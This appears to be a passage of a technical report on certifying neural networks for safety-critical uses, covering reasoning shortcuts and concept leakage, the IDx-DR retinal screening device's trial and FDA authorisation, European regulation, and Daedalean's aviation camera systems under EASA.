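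A shortcut doesn't harm the car's decisions as long as the car keeps its original rule. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that such a network is still usable if the only goal is to make accurate decisions that obey the rule. Its explanations are wrong, though, since it may stop for a child and record a red light. Its decisions can become dangerous when engineers reuse the network with another rule.

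Suppose they install it in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. During an emergency, the ambulance now stops only if the network reports a pedestrian. The 27 mappings divide as follows:

| Behaviour during an emergency | Mappings |
|---|---|
| Fails to stop for a pedestrian in at least one situation | 15 |
| Stops for every pedestrian, but also at red lights with nobody in the road | 8 |
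| Makes every decision correctly | 4 |

The 15 dangerous mappings classify a pedestrian as a red light when the pedestrian is alone, when a red light is also present, or in both cases. Tests in the car could not have revealed this, because all 27 mappings lead to the same decisions there.

### Concept scores on dashcam images

BDD-OIA contains dashcam images labeled with four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used it to train DeepProbLog with rules such as "if the car must stop, it must not move forward". The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of true cases a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

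| Training | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, plus a reward for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, plus the reward | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

When trained only on action labels, the network scored best or nearly best on actions and worst on concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. Some of the remaining errors come from the labels, because in many images of left turns the annotators had marked the concepts that justify the turn as absent.

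More recent results show that action accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model learns the concepts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) reduced BDD-OIA to six concepts and a choice between stopping and going forward, then compared several methods that learn from the decisions alone. Every method chose the right action in about 77% of images, but their F1 scores for concepts ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. Removing one term from the training formula of the paper's own method lowered its concept score from 0.36 to 0.11, while its action accuracy only fell from 76.8% to 76.6%.

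Shortcuts are only part of the problem. Song and Hoehndorf also trained a network with labels for all six concepts, and it scored only 0.46. Their networks used image features that stayed fixed during training, so some concepts may have been hard to recognise from them.

Their own method, which scored 0.36, adds expert knowledge about which concepts go together. For example, a traffic light is rarely red and green at once. A hard version of this rule gives the combination zero probability, while their soft version multiplies its probability by a factor below 1. If the expert is wrong, a hard rule can exclude a situation that really occurs, and the network then cannot learn from images of it. A wrong soft rule only makes the situation less probable. On BDD-OIA, the hard version scored about 0.33.

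### What the remedies achieve

Labelling the concepts is the most direct way to prevent shortcuts, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong on the others. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

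On simpler images, a few labels can greatly improve how well a network recognises concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to form a prototype. The closer a new image's list is to the prototype, the more probable the concept. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a puzzle with geometric shapes. The method assumes that images of the same concept produce similar lists. This is plausible for digits, but pedestrians vary much more and take up only a small part of a street scene.

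Training on several tasks at once can also rule out shortcuts. If the network from the driving example had to make the right decisions for both the car and the ambulance, only 4 of the 27 mappings would remain. Three of these are still wrong about red lights when a pedestrian is present, but all four report every pedestrian. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits was 0% when it learned only to add them, 38% when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8% when it learned both. Two digits that sum to 5 could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, but if their product is 6, they must be 2 and 3. The sum and product are the same whichever image is the 2, so the training pairs also need to share digits.

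Engineers have to choose the tasks with the rules in mind, and they can do some of this work before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Red light" and "pedestrian" are symmetrical in the car's rule because swapping them doesn't change it, but swapping them does change the ambulance's rule. According to the 2025 overview, the same work offers a program that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended mapping. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the rules and constraints in one matrix, and find that how engineers connect the rules to the network strongly affects how well it avoids shortcuts.

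If a shortcut remains possible, the network should at least be uncertain about the concepts involved. Ideally, it would report that an image shows either a pedestrian or a red light, with 50% probability each. The usual formula discourages this because it treats the concepts as independent. With r = q = 0.5, P(stop) is only 0.75, so training favours a network that is sure of one concept, even if it is the wrong one.

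BEARS (2024) addresses this by training several concept networks and rewarding them for disagreeing with each other. They can disagree only where the rules allow it, so their average is uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about concepts that the rules determine. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so each can depend on the ones before it. The next table shows its results on BDD-OIA. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

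| Method | F1, actions | F1, concepts | Calibration error, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BEARS | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| Diffusion model | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

DeepProbLog's concept score was 39.4 in the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of figures are evidently not on the same scale. Both newer methods in this table more than halve the calibration error, but they score two to three points lower on actions. Their concept predictions are still poor, but their confidence levels better indicate which predictions are unreliable. An ambulance could stop whenever the system has low confidence about whether there is a pedestrian or a red light.

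Engineers can also test for shortcuts without concept labels by training several networks on the same decisions and comparing their concepts. If the concepts differ, at least some of the networks have learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

### Grading knee X-rays through ten concepts

Concept labels are easier to obtain in medicine, where doctors often record the findings behind a diagnosis. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used such records to train a network that grades osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The first part of the model estimates ten concepts from the image, such as how narrow the joint space is and how large the bone spurs are. The second part calculates the grade from these ten estimates alone. IDx-DR, a retinal screening device, also detects lesions before reaching a decision.

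The second part of the knee X-ray model is a small network that learns from radiologists' grades, instead of the hand-written rules used in the driving example. Because it has only ten named inputs, it is far easier to analyse than a network that takes pixels as input.

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy in this case. The typical error on a four-level scale was about 0.42 for the best concept models and 0.44 for an ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the image. Radiologists assign the grade from much the same features, so the ten concepts contain most of the information the second part needs.

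A doctor who disagrees with the model's estimate of a concept can correct it, and the second part of the model then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's estimates with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work in a clinic, where doctors are in a hurry and may disagree with the recorded values.

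Correcting a concept's value also lets a certifier check whether the model responds to that concept as it should. If a doctor raises the value for bone spurs and the grade falls, something is wrong with the part of the model that predicts the grade from the concepts.

### Leakage

Concept bottleneck models usually pass scores, rather than yes-or-no answers, to the part that makes the final prediction. Leakage occurs when a score carries information about something other than its concept.

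The following example is invented. Suppose the grade depends partly on bone damage that is missing from the list of concepts. The network might learn to give "narrowed joint" a score of 0.90 if the bone is intact and 0.99 if it is damaged. A reviewer would read both scores as "the joint is narrowed". If the second part calculates the grade as

2 + 10 × (score − 0.90)

the result is 2.0 for intact bone and 2.9 for damaged bone. The model appears to grade these knees by their narrowed joints, but what separates them is bone damage. Correction also stops working. A doctor who confirms the narrowing by setting the score to 1 gets a grade of 3.0, even if the bone is intact.

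*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The researchers used two concepts, "the digit is a 4" and "the digit is a 5", to predict whether other digits were even or odd. Both concepts are false for every other digit, so they should be useless for this task. But the predictions were clearly better than guessing, so the concept scores must have contained other information about the digits' shapes. The obvious countermeasures did not fully prevent this.

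In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined which pixels affected each concept score and found that those pixels did not correspond to anything meaningful for the concept. A score for the colour of a bird's wing, for instance, should depend on the pixels that show the wing.

One response is to round every score to 0 (false) or 1 (true) before the second part uses it. In the invented example, 0.90 and 0.99 would both become 1, which would remove the information about bone damage. The model would then give both knees the same grade. It would be less accurate, but it would follow the rule that a reviewer reads.

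Koh and colleagues' results on photographs of 200 bird species give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. When they trained the second part on true-or-false labels for the concepts, the model misidentified 24% of the birds. When they trained both parts together, so that the species labels could shape the concept scores, it misidentified 20%. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5%. Leakage may explain only part of the four-point gap, since joint training can also help the model in legitimate ways.

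Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the loss of accuracy to an incomplete list of concepts and to the network predicting each concept separately. They let each concept depend on the ones before it and add a separate channel for information that the named concepts lack. With these changes, models with true-or-false concepts became about as accurate as those that leak.

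The 2023 driving experiments by Marconato and colleagues included an earlier model that used unnamed concepts alongside the named ones. It scored 70.8 for actions, close to DeepProbLog's 71.4, and 62.1 for concepts, much higher than DeepProbLog's score. The unnamed concepts at least make it visible that the named ones are not enough. But nobody can review a rule whose conditions include an unnamed concept, and a certifier would have to ask how often that concept changes the decision.

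Rounding does not prevent reasoning shortcuts, because all 27 mappings in the driving example already use true-or-false concepts. If the second part is also learned, its rule can be wrong too. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data includes every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. If odd digits count as 1 and even digits as 0, the rule "subtract the second from the first" is right for all the training data but gives −1 for the missing combination. In this model, both the concepts and the rule are wrong. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate, but Marconato and colleagues warn that the model may still not learn the right rule.

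### Combining a proof with concept error rates

Engineers could prove that the ambulance always stops if the "pedestrian" concept is true. Because the proof concerns only the rules, it would hold for all 27 mappings, including the 15 under which the ambulance sometimes fails to stop for a pedestrian. The overview warns of the same problem when engineers use a trained network to define the concepts in a safety property. If the network has learned a concept incorrectly, any proof will be about the wrong property.

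To make a claim about the road, engineers also need to know how often the network misses a pedestrian. Given the proof, the ambulance can fail to stop for a pedestrian only if the network misses that pedestrian, so

P(ambulance fails to stop | pedestrian) ≤ P(network misses pedestrian | pedestrian)

If the network misses 2% of pedestrians, the ambulance fails to stop for at most 2% of them. A decision that depends on several concepts can be wrong only if at least one of them is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of theirs. With 21 concepts and an error rate of 2% each, that limit is 42%, so a proof about long rules guarantees little unless the concepts are very accurate.

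The test images need to expose shortcuts. People often cross the road while cars wait at a red light, so a "pedestrian" concept that responds to red lights instead of people would look accurate on many street scenes. The test needs pedestrians at green lights and on roads without traffic lights, with a separate error rate for each condition. By the 3/n estimate, supporting a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 independent images per condition without a miss.

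If the second part of a knee model receives scores, a proof that assumes true-or-false inputs doesn't cover the software that runs. Engineers have to prove the rule for every score between 0 and 1. This should be feasible for a small network with ten inputs, since solvers can handle the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons. Engineers could prove, for example, that the grade never falls when the score for bone spurs rises. But if other information has leaked into that score, the proof is about a number that only partly measures bone spurs.

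Komendantskaya illustrates the steps of a complete safety proof with a car that keeps its distance from the one ahead. The network's inputs are the measured distance and relative speed, so the step that links the network to the road is mostly unit conversion. No formula provides that link for concepts like "pedestrian" or "bone spur", so measured error rates have to take its place. If engineers retrain the concept network but keep the rules, the proof about the rules remains valid, but they have to measure the error rates again.

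## IDx-DR: a retinal screening device and the evidence regulators took

IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage caused by diabetes. Like the knee X-ray model, it first looks for named medical findings and then derives its result from them. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means a clinic can act on the result without a doctor interpreting the images. The manufacturer has since renamed the device LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

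IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages small blood vessels in the retina and can cause blindness. Treatment works best at an early stage, so people with diabetes should have regular eye exams. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of them keep to the recommended schedule. IDx-DR is meant for primary care offices, whose staff can learn to take the retinal photographs in a few hours.

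### From photographs to a referral

An examination proceeds as follows:

1. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. Several detectors check whether the photographs show the right area and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If not, the operator tries again, if necessary after widening the patient's pupils with eye drops.
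3. Other detectors look for lesions, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels).
4. A further algorithm combines the outputs of the lesion detectors.
5. The clinic receives one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

Most of the lesion detectors are convolutional neural networks. Engineers trained each one separately to find one kind of lesion, using more than a million small image patches in total. The exception is the microaneurysm detector, which uses a bank of image features at several scales. The algorithm in step 4 also learned from data, so IDx-DR is not rule-based, unlike the driving models that use DeepProbLog. Abràmoff and colleagues give no rule for how many haemorrhages lead to a referral.

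Engineers can inspect the outputs that the detectors pass to the final algorithm. They can run the haemorrhage detector on images with and without haemorrhages and count its errors. If the device misses a patient, they can find out whether a detector overlooked a lesion or the final algorithm gave it too little weight. The device calculates its result from these outputs, so they don't have the fidelity problem of a decision tree fitted afterwards. Leakage is still possible if the detectors pass on scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and each network is still opaque inside. Outsiders cannot run these checks because the source code is proprietary.

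In the pivotal trial, the main study behind its authorisation, IDx-DR raised fewer false alarms in people over 65 than in younger people. Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that younger eyes often have a shiny membrane on the retina, which the device can mistake for exudates. An engineer could test this explanation by running the exudate detector alone on photographs of young, healthy eyes, whereas an undivided network would have no separate exudate detector to test.

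### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy enrolled at ten primary care sites in the United States. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial. An outside company locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to the system and the results until the data were final.

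After the device gave its result, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs through dilated pupils. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the device's result, and the majority decided. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye reached level 35 on the ETDRS scale, the standard scale of severity, or had macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. The main analysis identified oedema from the photographs alone, and a second analysis also used the OCT scans.

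Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a reference grade and a positive or negative result from the device.

| | Device: detected | Device: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The device detected the disease in 87.4% of the patients who had it (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of those who didn't (specificity). The headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model. The model adjusts specificity because the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes partway through the trial to get enough cases.

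Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device exceeded its preset thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates were above these thresholds, but the statistical test only had to rule out values below 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% threshold. The interval for specificity starts at 88.3%, which is above its threshold.

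The device also failed to give a result for 33 participants with a reference grade because their images were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases would lower sensitivity to 173 out of 208, or 83%. This would be too harsh, because clinics are instructed to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

IDx-DR, which works without a doctor, had a sensitivity of 87%, but ophthalmologists who examine patients' eyes directly also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists' average sensitivity, measured against the same severity scale, was 33%, 34% and 73%.

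### Errors that more screening does not fix

In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA gives the disease's slow progression as a reason for tolerating missed cases, since later screenings provide further chances to find it. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the same patient twice would be 12.6% × 12.6%, or 1.6%.

But the device's errors on repeated exams of the same patient are probably not independent. In a separate study, three operators examined 24 people ten times each with two cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. So if the device misses a patient today, it would probably miss them tomorrow. The disease gets worse over time, though, and in the pivotal trial the device detected every patient at level 43 or above, so it would probably find many of the missed patients later, at a more advanced stage.

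The trial also provides little evidence about differences between racial groups. Abràmoff and colleagues expect the lesion detectors to reduce racial bias, because a haemorrhage is a sign of the disease in every ethnic group. They found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but about 28% of the analysed participants were Black. If the disease was equally common in all groups, only about 56 of the 198 patients who had it were Black, and a trial of this size would fail to detect a real difference of ten percentage points in sensitivity more than half the time.

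A later trial showed how much measured sensitivity depends on the reference standard. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a successor that uses a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye. It detected 97.3% of the eyes that experts graded as diseased from the same handheld photographs, but only 79.6% of those graded as diseased from wider photographs and OCT scans. The successor missed 14 of the 60 eyes whose sight was at risk, mostly because the lesions lay outside the area the handheld camera captures. Experts who saw only the handheld photographs missed the same 14 eyes and nine more.

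This limits what inspecting the lesion detectors can achieve. An engineer could compare a detector's output with the lesions people marked on the same photograph and find no mistakes, even though the patient has the disease.

### What the FDA required

IDx-DR reached the market through a De Novo request, the FDA's route for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. Such a decision also creates a category for similar devices and sets its "special controls", the conditions that every device in the category has to meet. For retinal diagnostic software, they are:

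- **Software documentation** based on a hazard analysis. It has to describe the algorithms in full, the effect of the camera hardware, cybersecurity, and what happens if a component fails.
- **Clinical data** on sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals. The tests have to reflect the expected conditions of use and measure how results vary between operators and cameras.
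- **A training programme** for taking and processing the images.
- **Tests with users** to find out whether the training works.
- **A protocol for changes**, which states how large a technical change has to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- **Labelling** with instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical results.

None of these conditions requires lesion detectors or an explanation of individual results. The one that comes closest requires a full description of the algorithms, but a manufacturer could meet it for a single network without separate lesion detectors by describing the network's architecture and training.

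The FDA briefly discusses the lesion detectors in the software review section of its summary, next to the protocol for changes. It notes that the design can analyse "specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist", and that IDx will make future improvements within a consistent, medically relevant framework. When the FDA weighs benefits against risks, it cites the trial's sensitivity and specificity and the share of patients who received a result, but not the lesion detectors. To reduce the risk of false results, it relies on clinical testing, software verification and the protocol for changes, with labelling as an extra measure against missed cases.

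Regulators therefore seem to have relied mainly on the trial. The device's design may have reassured reviewers in ways the published summary doesn't record, but it couldn't have replaced the trial. IDx also submitted conventional software documents, including requirements and traceability, much like those IEC 62304 calls for, but these don't solve the problem of tracing a network's weights to requirements.

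### Two later devices

Manufacturers of similar devices can use a shorter route, 510(k), if they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Two manufacturers named IDx-DR as the existing device, which makes it possible to see whether the FDA required a similar design.

EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, also consists of several networks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, the networks perform specific classification tasks and the system combines their results. In the clearance documents that Innolitics' *EyeArt* reproduces, the manufacturer acknowledges that its algorithms differ from those of IDx-DR. It argues that the differences raise no new safety issues and that clinical performance data support them. The FDA agreed that the devices were substantially equivalent.

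AEYE-DS followed in 2022. The summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* describes an analytics module that takes in photographs and reports their quality and whether disease is present. It mentions no separate lesion detectors, but says the software analyses "specific disease features". The FDA used nearly the same words for IDx-DR, so the phrase is weak evidence of how a device is built.

| Device | Published design | Cases of disease in the analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
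|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | lesion detectors and a learned combination | 198 patients | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| EyeArt, largest primary care group | several networks for specific tasks | 99 eyes | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| AEYE-DS | one analytics module | 57 patients | 93.0% | 91.4% |

AEYE-DS had to pass a stricter test than IDx-DR. The lower ends of its confidence intervals had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and they were 83.3% and 88.2%. But with only 57 cases, the interval for sensitivity extends to 97% and overlaps with that of IDx-DR. The trials also recruited different patients. The figures therefore don't establish that an undivided design is more accurate, but they make it hard to argue that the FDA considers lesion detectors necessary.

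The two manufacturers disagree about what matters. In the 2024 trial report, Abràmoff and colleagues claim that lesion detectors are more robust to small changes in an image, are less affected by retinal pigmentation and need less computation than a "straight shot" network, which goes directly from image to diagnosis. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of AEYE-DS, which several of them helped develop. They criticise IDx-DR for its sensitivity and for needing eye drops in about a quarter of patients. Neither group has compared the two designs on the same patients.

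### Replacing one part at a time

A system divided into parts is easier to change. In 2022 the manufacturer of IDx-DR replaced the component that judges image quality. According to the documents in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the manufacturer ran the new version on stored images from 850 participants in the pivotal trial instead of recruiting new patients. Sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%, while the share of participants who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%.

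The FDA accepted this evidence, although it is weaker than a new trial in one respect, because engineers who already know the results for a set of images can adjust a new version to suit those images, even unintentionally. The test measured the whole device, from photograph to result. Knowing which part had changed made it easier to decide what to test, but nobody inferred the device's accuracy from its parts.

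DeepMind's system for OCT scans, which De Fauw and colleagues described in 2018, makes its intermediate stage more visible. *Self-Supervised OCT Representation Learning with Local Dimensionality Regularization* summarises the system as combining a map of the eye's tissues with disease assessment and referral advice. The first network labels every point of the scan with a type of tissue or fluid. The second takes only this map as input and recommends how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist.

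An ophthalmologist can lay the map over the scan and look for mistakes, such as fluid marked where there is none. This is a better check than a score for "fluid present" because the map also shows where the network found fluid and how much. Splitting the system into two networks also helped when De Fauw and colleagues switched to another make of scanner. The new images looked different but showed the same anatomy, so the team retrained only the first network.

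The second network is still learned, so a correct map can lead to the wrong recommendation. But an engineer can test the network separately by editing the map, for example by removing all the fluid, just as a certifier can change a concept's value in the knee X-ray model.

A system can have a readable intermediate stage without losing accuracy. *iERM* (2023) describes a two-stage system that grades the severity of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina. The system first outlines the relevant structures in the scan and then assigns a grade. It was more accurate than an ordinary network that classified the scans directly.

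### What the FDA accepts now

The FDA required IDx-DR to have a protocol for changes, which determines when the manufacturer must submit a new application. A newer instrument, the predetermined change control plan, lets manufacturers avoid many of those applications. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA first published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. It has begun to build the plans into device categories, and in June 2026 it set special controls for a type of radiology software with a change control plan (FDA, 2026).

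A second guidance document covers the whole life of an AI device, from design to monitoring after sale. The FDA published a 67-page draft in January 2025, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Under it, developers should describe the model's architecture openly, validate the device in representative populations and watch for declining performance, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. In early 2026, the FDA had the final version on its lower-priority "B-List" of planned guidance. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May.

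The draft treats explanations of a device's output as optional. It recommends that manufacturers test any they include, since a poorly designed explanation can mislead users. This recommendation is the closest the draft comes to a fidelity requirement, but it sets no minimum fidelity and no method for measuring it.

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published joint transparency principles in 2024. The principles encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. A manufacturer of an undivided network can follow them by stating that the logic is not available.

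### European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* lists EyeArt in class IIb, the second highest. Before a device in this class can go on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. The regulation requires clinical evidence, risk management and a sound development process, but it does not require software to explain its results.

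The AI Act adds a second set of obligations. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists AI-based safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, among the high-risk uses. Diagnostic software that needs a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation is also high-risk. The Commission gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, for example about a job application or public benefits.

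For high-risk systems, the Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", which of its features help explain its output, which leaves room for devices without such features. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. This right doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act doesn't set a minimum fidelity for explanations.

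The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk obligations for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main legal test for a retinal screener in Europe.

### Should a regulator require explanations?

Supporters of relying on trials point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain an AI system's decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation protects patients better. A plausible but wrong explanation may persuade a doctor to accept a mistaken result. If the most accurate device were an undivided network, banning it would harm patients. For example, a device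 with 93% sensitivity finds 60 more cases among 1,000 people with retinopathy than one with 87%.

*Artificial intelligence for precision therapeutics in age-related macular degeneration* (2026) argues that systems nobody can interpret may lose doctors' trust and be harder to approve. The approvals of retinal screeners are evidence against the second claim. Some evidence suggests that explanations help doctors who read images themselves. *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (2021) found that ophthalmologists diagnosed a fungal eye infection more accurately with an AI system that explained its output than with one that didn't, and inexperienced readers benefited most. This finding doesn't carry over to IDx-DR, which is used in clinics where nobody reads the images. An explanation of its output would mainly help engineers, regulators and the specialist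 who sees the patient next.

A stronger argument for explanations is that a trial can miss faults that people can find by reading the model. The diabetes model described earlier predicted low risk for patients with a fungal nail infection. A trial would have found it accurate as long as doctors kept giving these patients preventive care, and would have missed the danger of following its advice. Trials of retinal screeners have a similar gap. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy, and few trials measure what happens to patients afterwards.

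A general duty to explain would do little about such faults unless the explanations also had to be faithful to the network. A manufacturer could attach a decision tree that matches the network on 85% of images but might omit the rule that matters. Requiring a testable intermediate stage, such as lesions or a tissue map, would be more useful because the device's result depends on that stage. However, this would exclude networks without a separate intermediate stage, and so far no trial has shown that it would make patients safer. A regulator could instead require such a stage only where trial evidence is weakest, for example when a manufacturer wants to change the camera without running a new trial.

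Another option is to hold someone liable for errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the device's results in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. It gives the manufacturer a financial reason to find faults, whether or not anyone outside the company can interpret the algorithm.

How far trial evidence can replace explanations also depends on the acceptable error rate. IDx-DR missed one in eight patients with the disease, and the FDA accepted this because the disease progresses slowly and many patients would otherwise have had no examination. If the device were allowed to miss only one in 10,000 patients with the disease, then by the 3/n estimate, showing this would require testing 30,000 such patients with no misses. About a quarter of the participants in the pivotal trial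 had the disease, so a trial with a similar proportion would need more than 120,000 people.

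## Daedalean's camera systems: what aviation certification accepts

Daedalean is a Swiss company that develops neural networks to find runways and other aircraft in camera images. Between 2019 and 2021, it ran two joint projects with EASA, the European aviation regulator, to work out what evidence to require before such a network could fly. The FDA could rely on a trial with 819 analysed patients for IDx-DR, but the failure rates that aviation requires are too low to measure that way. EASA therefore asks mainly for evidence about how engineers built and tested the network. It has since published objectives based on the projects' results, and these can be used to check how useful an extracted rule would be to an aviation certifier.

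### Landing and traffic detection

The first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, studied a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, studied a system that detects nearby aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for choosing traffic detection: it could make flying safer, it is about as complex as future AI products will be, and more autonomous aircraft may depend on it.

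In such a system, conventional software filters the network's outputs and tracks each object from image to image, so one bad image need not matter. How much this helps depends on whether errors persist across images. Suppose, for illustration, that the network detects an approaching aircraft in 80% of images, and the tracker reports it after three detections in five images. If the misses are independent, the tracker reports the aircraft 94% of the time. If the misses come from sun glare that hides the aircraft in either all five images or none, the tracker reports it only 80% of the time.

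The projects produced concepts and no approvals. The second report has a disclaimer that its contents should not create any expectations about future certification.

### A second V for the data

Engineers usually draw aviation development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests check the finished parts against them up the right side. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the steps that involve data and training, which makes a W. For the traffic detector, the steps would be roughly as follows:

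1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the network has to achieve, such as the distance at which it must detect a small aircraft, and the conditions in which it has to work.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images that match those conditions and divide them into three sets, for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the types of network to try, the measures of success and the training software.
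4. **Training.** They train several candidates, compare them on the validation set and select one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the selected network on the test set, which nobody has used so far, and study its failures.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification of the converted network.** They check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour and that it runs fast enough.
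8. **Independent check of data and learning.** They confirm that the datasets were suitable and that the tests covered what they should.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against the requirements from the first step.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because engineers who see the test results, retrain the network and test it again on the same images are starting to fit the network to the test. EASA warns in its concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024, that they may then need a new test set.

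Step 7 exists because the network is trained on one computer and runs on a different one in the aircraft. To fit the aircraft's hardware, engineers often shrink the network or store its weights with fewer digits, and the rounding can change close decisions, as it can with ACAS Xu. Graphics processors are also difficult because EASA's existing hardware guidance does not cover their specific features.

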